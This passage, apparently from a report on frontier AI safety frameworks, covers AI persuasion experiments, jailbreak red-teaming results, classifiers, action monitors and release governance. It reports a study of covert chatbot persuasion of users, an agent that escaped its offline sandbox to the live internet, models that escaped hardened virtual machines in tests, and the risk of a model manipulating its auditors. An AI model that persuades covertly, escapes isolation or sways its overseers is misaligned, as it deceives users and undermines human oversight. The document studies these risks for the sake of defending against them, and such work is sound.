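| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

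The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Even so, no individual persuader's estimated effect was higher than the AI average.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

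Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's lead. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more such claims changed more minds.

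This finding makes it harder to distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. The total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate ones, even though a conversation full of facts looks like rational persuasion. Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false. Few people can check 37 claims in 14 minutes, so the AI may be persuading people with arguments they have no real chance to evaluate. Under Google DeepMind's definition, this would count as manipulation only if the model deliberately bypassed their judgement.

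When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also found no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

The results would have been a problem for OpenAI under its 2023 framework. A model that beats champion debaters is clearly more persuasive than an ordinary person in a text conversation, which was the standard for Medium. OpenAI would have had to decide whether such a model was High, and it could not have released one that stayed at High even with safeguards. The experiments included one of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5.4.

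### Eight weeks of covert argument

The people in those experiments had agreed to spend a quarter of an hour discussing politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 people entered one of three groups at random:

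- For eight weeks, the covert group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It did so only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.
- The control group had an ordinary chatbot for the same period.
- The open-persuasion group also had an ordinary chatbot, followed by one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

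Velez and colleagues then asked participants about a payment of $1,500 a month and counted support as a vote in favour. Eight weeks of covert argument moved the vote by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation moved it by 21 points (17 to 25). On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was just large enough to distinguish from zero and was about a tenth the size of the open effect.

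Part of the explanation is that the covert message rarely came up. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, two thirds of the covert group had not seen the message, so the researchers added suggested topics and an economic news story to the service for all three groups. Even then, 40% of the covert group never saw it.

Even among the people the message reached, Velez and colleagues estimate that its effect was less than a fifth of the open conversation's. The chatbot typically devoted 54 words to the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

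Timing exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because participants in the open-persuasion group answered the questions immediately after their conversation. The covert message's effect was about three times the group average among people who had an opening for it within a day of the survey. That was still less than a third of the effect of open persuasion, so timing alone cannot explain the gap.

The experiment tests the specific danger of a company secretly instructing its own chatbot to influence users. It is less informative about a political campaign that starts conversations with voters, because the campaign chooses the subject and can argue as forcefully as it likes. The campaign would, however, have difficulty getting voters to stay for a long discussion.

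### Why a threshold is hard to set

A small effect on many people can matter more than a large effect on a few. If a chatbot used by ten million voters shifted their vote by 1 point, it would change 100,000 votes. Open conversations that shifted the vote of 100,000 people by 21 points would change 21,000. The second method would score far higher on a test of persuasive ability, although it changed only about a fifth as many votes.

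Small effects also take large samples to measure. If applied to those ten million voters, the interval in the covert experiment runs from 160,000 votes away from the intended side to 370,000 toward it. Velez and colleagues would have needed about 18,000 people to complete the study, seven times as many as did, to reduce the margin of error to 1 point. Few developers could run an eight-week experiment on that scale for each new model.

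Velez and colleagues recommend that evaluations measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use, as well as how persuasive it is. They cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026. A developer cannot determine reach by testing a model, because it depends on factors such as how many people use the model, what they ask about, and whether someone connects it to a messaging service. The developer can estimate such rates from earlier models, but can observe them for a new model only after release.

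Ethics limits what researchers can test. Akbulut and colleagues used invented products and small sums because they consider it indefensible to cause participants real harm. They have to infer what a person might do with their savings or medical treatment from that person's willingness to give up a few dollars. King says that people may be easier to influence on deeply held personal beliefs, and that Google DeepMind is still working out how to study such cases ethically.

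Even perfect measurements would not settle how much influence is too much. OpenAI's governance framework counts harm as severe if, for example, a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, but a stolen election might involve neither. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to harm on a severe scale without giving a number of votes, people or dollars. A number would not be enough anyway, because an honest campaign might move as many voters as a manipulative one.

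A threshold set at the persuasiveness of human experts would be easier to apply, but it may no longer be useful. The models that beat the debaters were already in public use. A company using this threshold would have to treat many current models as dangerous, although Velez and colleagues' results suggest that these models change few minds in everyday conversations.

### What monitoring would miss

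The evidence on reach supports OpenAI's doubts about relying on pre-release tests, since a model can be extremely persuasive in an experiment but have little influence in ordinary use. That evidence does not show that monitoring works, however. OpenAI can watch for suspicious patterns on its own service, but it can't monitor a campaign that runs another company's open model on its own computers.

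A company's monitoring is also a poor safeguard against the company itself. Managers who secretly told a chatbot to favour a policy would control the team responsible for detecting it. Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits, in which outsiders regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers change. Some users might also notice. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and was less willing to keep using it.

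Monitoring after release would come too late if a model had already influenced its developer's own staff. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned AI system could sway the judgement of its auditors. An experiment on voters would not directly measure a model's influence on auditors, but a developer that never tests persuasion before release would have little idea how much to trust a reviewer who had spent weeks talking to the model.

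Google DeepMind's framework provides for both tests before release and monitoring afterward. If a Gemini model reached the manipulation threshold, Google DeepMind would have to judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model to the public.

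## The safeguards that a crossed threshold requires

In September 2026 OpenAI released three GPT-6 models with two sets of safeguards. GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability, so OpenAI built new protections for it. The company treated the two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as High in cyber and biology, and gave them the safeguards it used for the previous generation.

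Every safeguard fails sometimes, so developers combine several. Most safeguards target misuse by people, but a model that might act without permission also needs monitoring.

| Safeguard | Risk it reduces | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | People getting dangerous help just by asking | Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the refusals |
| Classifiers that check inputs and outputs | Dangerous exchanges that the refusals miss | Harm that becomes visible only across many conversations |
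| Action against accounts | Persistent misuse that forms a pattern | Harm done before anyone acts |
| Vetted access | Strangers using the most dangerous abilities | Dishonest members, or hackers who take over a member's account |
| Protection of model weights | Theft, after which the developer controls nothing | Attackers stronger than the defences allow for |
| Monitoring of the model's own actions | Unauthorised actions by the model | Actions that the monitor misses or catches too late |

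Layered safeguards help most when they fail on different requests. Suppose a model fails to refuse one dangerous request in ten, and a classifier also misses one in ten. Only one dangerous request in a hundred gets past both if their mistakes are unrelated, but the classifier adds nothing if it misses the same requests as the model. For this reason, OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers.

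### How the layers work

Classifiers are separate AI systems that monitor a conversation and can stop the main model from answering. OpenAI runs a fast classifier on every conversation to detect whether the subject is biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it is, a slower model assesses how dangerous the answer would be and blocks it if necessary. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also has classifiers that read the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause an answer while another system checks it.

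If an account sets off these systems often enough, OpenAI may review it, restrict it or ban it. OpenAI can also switch the account to a stricter version of Astra that refuses most dual-use cyber work, which could serve either defence or attack. OpenAI calls account-level action "a coarse tool", because it can also affect legitimate defenders.

Under vetted access, the developer relaxes some of the restrictions for users who prove who they are and what they do. OpenAI continues to monitor these users and still refuses them the most dangerous kinds of help.

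These safeguards work only while the model runs on systems the developer controls. A thief with the weights could run the model elsewhere without classifiers or monitoring and train away its refusals. Protecting the weights is therefore part of preventing misuse.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

Anthropic first used its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 now refers to a set of safeguards, not a class of models. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) divides these safeguards into measures against misuse and measures against theft.

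The misuse measures focus on universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many different requests. Experts had told Anthropic that making a weapon takes a long time and that most of the help a model could give would come through repeated conversations. One leaked answer would therefore matter much less than a reliable way to get hundreds of them. The measures do not aim to hide single facts that anyone can look up.

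Anthropic defined which uses are prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable, then trained its classifiers on artificial examples of each. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. A slower but more accurate monitoring system checks conversations afterwards, too late to stop them. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report universal jailbreaks and hires firms to look for them on public forums and black markets. It aims to strengthen its classifiers against a new jailbreak within days or weeks.

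Anthropic uses more than 100 security controls to protect model weights from theft. For example, an employee who needs access to the weights must get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights took up one terabyte and the network let out one megabyte per second, copying them would take more than 11 days, which would give the security team time to notice.

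ASL-3 security is meant to protect against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees. It is not meant to protect against governments that specifically target Anthropic, or insiders with access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level would not add much to what a government could already do. That argument applies to known weapons, but it weakens as models get closer to helping with novel ones.

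A strong classifier also gives no protection where a company has not switched it on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap from May 2025 to April 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. Red-teaming the classifiers could not have revealed the gap, because the fault was in where Anthropic applied them.

### What Anthropic recommends at higher thresholds

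For each threshold, Anthropic's current policy sets out what the company itself plans to do and what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons (CB-1) | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
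| Novel weapons (CB-2) | Extend equally strong protections to more kinds of request, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Show the same for well-resourced groups, probably with security near RAND level 4 |
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Report on its models' abilities and tendencies, and on its monitoring | Show that models will not carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
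| Automated research | Research stronger security, log all critical AI development, and get outside review of its risk reports | Show that neither leading states nor the company's own insiders could use the model to cause a catastrophe |

The recommendations become very demanding at the threshold for automated research, where a developer would need controls that stop even its chief executive from misusing an internal model. It would also have to allow for the possibility that its AI systems had manipulated the evidence about their own safety.

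Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if it stopped to build such protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would determine how fast the field moves. The reasoning is plausible, but it means the firmest promises apply to the lowest threshold. Even at the automated-research threshold, which Anthropic says it has met, its plan includes ambitious security research but no commitment to a particular level of security.

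The policy also no longer lists the controls that future models will need, because Anthropic found such lists too rigid. As with test results, the company instead relies on an overall argument that the risk is low, which gives outsiders less to check.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with strong restrictions, and Claude Mythos 5, without the restrictions on cybersecurity, to a small group of organisations that defend important software.

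When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The same happens if someone seems to be collecting Fable's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic tells users whenever it makes this switch. More than 95% of early sessions involved no switch, and in those sessions Fable worked essentially as well as Mythos. On tests that trigger the classifiers, Anthropic reports that Fable scores about as well as Opus 4.8.

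Anthropic can also lift the restrictions for one field at a time. It planned to give selected biology researchers a version that removed the biology and chemistry blocks but kept the cyber blocks, since biologists rarely need help with hacking. According to Anthropic, by November organisations could apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, one for life sciences and one for cybersecurity.

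This arrangement let Anthropic sell the model widely while still unsure how dangerous it was. For example, Anthropic was not certain that Fable 5.1 fell short of the novel-weapons threshold, as it had judged, so it kept Fable 5's biological safeguards. With a single version, it would have had to restrict either every user or none.

The split does not protect against theft. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so anyone who stole them would have the model without the classifiers that make Fable safer. The split also depends on how well Anthropic checks its applicants and monitors them afterwards. The company keeps records of all traffic to both versions for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. This helps it find attacks that are spread across many requests, but somewhat reduces customers' privacy.

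### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra

To reduce misuse of Astra for cyberattacks, OpenAI put more effort than before into the model's own refusals. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

These figures describe the model alone, without classifiers or account checks. They also somewhat exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI used AI attackers to write prompts that would defeat earlier GPT models, which partly explains Sol's low score. The gap was even larger in biology, where Sol refused only 10.3% of the jailbreak prompts in the most severe group and Astra refused 98.2%. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise one attacker's style.

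A refusal rate of 91.5% would not be enough by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI also needs safeguards that detect repeated attempts.

Vetted defenders can use Astra through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The difference it makes is largest for tasks that closely resemble an attack:

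| Type of request | Completed under standard restrictions | Completed with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrating that a flaw is exploitable | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorised simulated attacks | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Daybreak Blue also lets Astra complete all of OpenAI's test tasks in finding, analysing and patching flaws. Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the arbitrary cyber requests in a separate test, so the programme leaves some restrictions in place. These results measure how precisely OpenAI has relaxed its blocks, but not how well it identifies dishonest applicants.

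OpenAI added a monitor to address the risk that Astra might act on its own. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and follows its actions while it works, and can pause or end the task if it finds a serious problem. Because the monitor runs alongside the model, a harmful action may finish before the monitor responds. In some products, it can send a warning but cannot stop the task automatically.

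### How developers judge that safeguards are enough

Neither company requires unbreakable safeguards. Under the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic has to show that attackers with realistic resources are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently, and that it would find and fix a jailbreak before the jailbreak made much difference. The standard sets no pass mark for red-teaming, because a company that can fix problems quickly may be able to tolerate more of them.

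Anthropic reported that outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and found none. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because if jailbreaks turned up at random, finding none in 1,000 hours would still be consistent with an average of one every 330 hours or so, at 95% confidence. The UK AI Security Institute also made progress towards a universal jailbreak during brief testing.

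The evidence on Astra is also mixed. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, even though they could see more of how the safeguards responded than an ordinary user can. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks, which it then took steps to block. One part of this automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours to run Astra. When OpenAI assesses a jailbreak, it considers how much forbidden help the jailbreak provides and how much it reduces the model's ability, because a confused model is of little use to an attacker.

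SecureBio's test of the biology safeguards allowed for mistakes in both directions:

| Model | Refused requests that it should refuse | Allowed harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 95.3% |

Astra still answered about one in six of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. Some of these answers may have been harmless, since SecureBio had found that Sol's answers to such requests varied in risk. The improvement also came with a rise in the share of harmless requests that the system blocked, from 1% to 4.7%.

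Companies and governments can disagree about how serious a jailbreak is. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not immediately verify its users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak was minor because much weaker models could produce the same results. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

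Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks. Their draft would rate each jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. These ratings would make a count of jailbreaks more informative, because ten minor ones may matter less than one that works for everything.

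### What the safeguards cost

Developers block some legitimate work on purpose. Anthropic sets its cyber classifiers to stop requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being dangerous, and it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifier it added in June flagged ordinary coding and debugging even more often.

A classifier can wrongly block many legitimate requests because so few requests are malicious. Suppose 100 of every million requests are malicious, and a classifier blocks 99% of those and 1% of the rest. It would block 99 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, or about 100 legitimate requests for each malicious one.

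The effect also shows up in tasks that don't involve cybersecurity. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scores 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computer tasks. The whole difference comes from cyber safeguards.

Biologists had a harder time at first, because Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic reduced these blocks by about 85% in August but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that many of the original blocks affected low-risk work. Researchers in the fields still blocked must apply for special access or use a weaker model.

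Safeguards can also delay development. In August, OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The delay went beyond the two-week training pause after the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August and some smaller experiments for longer. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

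Monitoring requires computing power and staff for as long as it runs. OpenAI estimates that it takes roughly 20% extra computing power, though this varies a good deal between kinds of work. When the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to stop the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### Why open-weight release is different

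A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of these safeguards. Users can run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot check their requests, ban them or verify who they are. The model's refusals remain at first, but people can train them away cheaply. Anthropic acknowledges in its ASL-3 report that it might be "difficult or impossible" for a model with public weights to pass the red-teaming that the standard requires.

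The developer also cannot take back a model once its weights are published. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June and returned it with a better classifier. If it had published the weights, existing copies would have stayed in use, even if somebody later discovered a dangerous ability in them. The developer therefore has to decide before release whether the model would be safe without safeguards, even after other people retrain it and give it better tools.

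OpenAI took this approach with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. The company retrained the model, as a skilled attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version did not reach High. OpenAI also compared the model's biology skills with those of existing open models and found that releasing the model would add little. The retraining test is much closer to the real danger than a test of refusals would be, but it covers only the methods OpenAI tried at the time.

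The method works for a model that stays below the threshold. If an open-weight model reached High after such retraining, the developer could not rely on classifiers or account bans and would have to keep the weights private or release a less capable model.

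## How test results become a release decision

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability, and said it believed the model's safeguards were sufficient for release. The company made both judgements itself, which is normal under today's safety frameworks. Companies differ in who takes part in such decisions and who can overrule them.

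### Who decides

At OpenAI, staff present the evidence to the Safety Advisory Group in two reports. The Capabilities Report contains the test results and anything that might affect how people interpret them. The Safeguards Report lists the ways a release could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and the residual risk. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stricter conditions.

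OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't block a release. The company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's advice, so members can't stop a launch by withholding it. Leadership appoints members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. A member who often argued against launches might therefore not be reappointed.

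The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. But OpenAI can release a model without the committee's prior approval. If directors object after a launch, they can have the model withdrawn, but they cannot undo harm it has already done. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so leaders who overrule the group know that their colleagues may find out.

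The strength of this process also depends on the staff who do the assessments. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic builds its process around a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report covers all the company's public models and some internal ones. Company experts draft it, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects directors.

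The board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. The extra check makes sense because every company in a race could use that argument to excuse its next release. However, Anthropic does not specify who decides whether its case relies on the argument heavily enough to require approval.

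Anthropic also releases models between Risk Reports. It publishes a separate risk analysis for a new model only if it considers the model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The Responsible Scaling Officer still approves relevant releases, but the board and the Trust have no regular vote on them.

At Google DeepMind, a model that reaches an alert threshold triggers a response plan. Under the 2025 versions of the company's framework, internal councils were responsible for approving these plans. The decision stays inside the company, as it does at OpenAI and Anthropic.

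### How the Astra decision unfolded

OpenAI published enough about Astra for outsiders to follow most of the decision by date.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 July | OpenAI starts handling the Hugging Face breach as a security incident |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and pauses some work on the model |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week training pause and says its largest planned run is still on hold |
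| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |
| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra is Critical and that its safeguards are sufficient |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |

OpenAI based its August decision on a few days of test results and expert assessments. It reached its conclusion one evening and announced it the next day. It also voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release, an official told Axios.

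The pause covered only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By 18 August, some training and testing of the model met them, but a significant number of projects were still waiting. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that, even during the pause, OpenAI said it would eventually release Astra. The company was therefore deciding when and on what terms to release the model, more than whether to release it. OpenAI announced that the safeguards were good enough only 25 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical capability.

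### What the cyber finding caused

Press reports in August often treated the Hugging Face breach and the Astra finding as a single story, and OpenAI's statements made them hard to separate. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that after the breach it had paused training to make its training systems more secure.

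The dates support the second account. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had already completed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets. The pause must therefore have begun by 4 August, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. That conclusion cannot have started the pause, though it may have affected what OpenAI required before resuming.

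OpenAI's posts allow a rough division of the other measures:

| Measure | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Stopping research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with possible internet access | Hugging Face breach |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Hugging Face breach |
| Monitoring all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face breach |
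| Holding back the largest planned run until 28 August | Both |
| Pausing Astra work that did not meet the stricter security requirements | Cyber finding |
| Monitoring all use of Astra with tools, not only in training and tests | Cyber finding |
| Delaying the release and limiting advanced cyber work at first to a small group of testers | Cyber finding |

The threshold thus affected Astra, but much of the summer's slowdown would probably have happened without it. Fortune reports that OpenAI paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns for the first time. A breach of another company's systems, rather than a test score, prompted that pause, at least initially.

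### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

For Critical models, OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not written such a standard in 2025, but it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra on 7 August. It could not rule out that the model was Critical, but it had not yet concluded that it was. For High capability in biology, the company has treated the same degree of doubt as enough to require the full safeguards. If it had been equally cautious here, it would have stopped all work on Astra until it had specified a Critical standard.

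In OpenAI's defence, the security requirements it introduced in August can be seen as the start of such a standard, and the work that continued had to meet them. On 1 September the company also said that safeguards for a Critical cyber model must robustly prevent attackers from using Astra against hardened critical systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. But these goals have no pass mark, so outsiders can read how often Astra refused requests in jailbreak tests but not what score would have been too low.

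OpenAI's framework allows the release of a Critical model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so releasing Astra did not in itself violate it. The threshold delayed Astra's release and changed its terms, as intended. Outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was because OpenAI had not announced a release date.

OpenAI judged its own safeguards, which is the weaker part of the process. The company had gathered outside evidence, including tests by private red teams, but its leaders decided whether that evidence was sufficient, and they also bore the commercial cost of waiting. The 1 September announcement does not mention the Safety Advisory Group, so readers cannot tell from it whether the group had doubts or asked for conditions that leadership rejected, and it would have been hard for outsiders to tell whether the decision was right.

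### Why a gate at public release comes too late

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a gate at public release would not have applied to it.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the OpenAI models in the breach were "operating with reduced safeguards to allow for full testing of cyber risks". OpenAI later tested the safeguards that its public products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the breach, which means the company was protecting its customers' use of its models better than its own research.

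Employees' everyday use of a model can also reveal problems that pre-release tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long tasks, that a limited number of employees used before any release. Its persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

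This example supports both careful internal use and stricter controls on that use. OpenAI might have found these failures only among its customers if it had kept the model isolated until release, and the failures could have done more damage if every employee had had unrestricted access from the start. A company that expands access gradually can learn from small failures, provided that somebody is watching the model and can stop it.

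Waiting until release also makes safety work more expensive. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing much of the risk management before the final training run, to reduce the burden. A company that plans for a danger beforehand can develop safeguards while the model trains. If it discovers the danger only after months of training, it has to choose between an expensive delay and a release with hurried safeguards.

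### How companies gate internal use

OpenAI's 2025 framework already covered important AI agents that only staff would use, if they were a substantial advance on earlier systems. The company could also choose to assess a model partway through development if it expected the model to pose a severe risk before release. Both rules depend on recognising in advance which models are dangerous, which OpenAI failed to do with the model that broke into Hugging Face.

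Anthropic relies more on disclosure. If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The next Risk Report must also cover any internal model that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Outsiders learn about dangerous internal models through these rules, but the company may already be using a model when it publishes the analysis.

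Google DeepMind extends its safeguards for misalignment and automated AI research to high-risk internal use. That is closer to a gate, although the company decides which uses are high-risk.

### The September pause and safety cases

Less than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI had to stop training again. On 20 September, an AI agent that was supposed to be using an offline copy of the web reached the live internet and sent questions to another organisation's chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported. The pause lasted until 1 October.

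OpenAI explained the decision in terms of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use them. Unlike a list of test results, a safety case explains why the evidence supports the conclusion and what has to be true for the argument to hold.

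OpenAI's safety case for its training runs mainly assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The first assumption was false, but the second held. Writing the argument down helps because, when an assumption fails, the company can identify every other activity that depends on it and has good reason to pause those runs even if nothing has yet gone wrong in them. But the safety case did not reveal the gap in the network restrictions beforehand, and its conclusion depended on an assumption that nobody had tested thoroughly enough.

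On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI called for structured safety documents before any company continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star". The company doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

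OpenAI resumed training frontier models with no live internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. It also had its strongest models attack the new barriers, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. A company is better off finding such weaknesses in its own tests, but the results also show why it can't assume isolation will keep working.

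### Reviews at each stage

In November, OpenAI described a broader system that divides a model's life into three stages. A model must pass a safety review of its behaviour and safeguards before it moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives a detailed account.

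| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use inside isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work outside those systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | Individuals and organisations use it | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

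The second stage is much riskier than the first because the model can reach the internet, staff messages, and the company's source code and infrastructure. OpenAI first tests whether the model evades safety restrictions. Some of these tests replay records of earlier coding work by its staff. OpenAI also checks how easy the model is to monitor, since a model that writes down its intention to cheat, for example, is easier to catch.

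The internal gate therefore depends heavily on a model's tendencies, which are harder to measure than the abilities that the Preparedness Framework's thresholds describe. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. Once staff start using a model outside isolation, however, OpenAI has to rely on alignment more. To compensate, it continues to monitor everything its frontier models do in internal use and applies the same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse as in its public products.

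Before an external release, OpenAI runs more tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and reviews the alerts that monitoring raised during internal use. The alerts show how the model behaved in real work, which a benchmark cannot do. The Safety Advisory Group may review decisions at any of the three stages, and the board committee oversees them.

OpenAI has also built a central system called Control Room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In the September incident, monitoring detected the problem within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. Control Room shortens only the time between the order and the stop, so it would have made little difference in September if most of the delay came from people deciding what to do.

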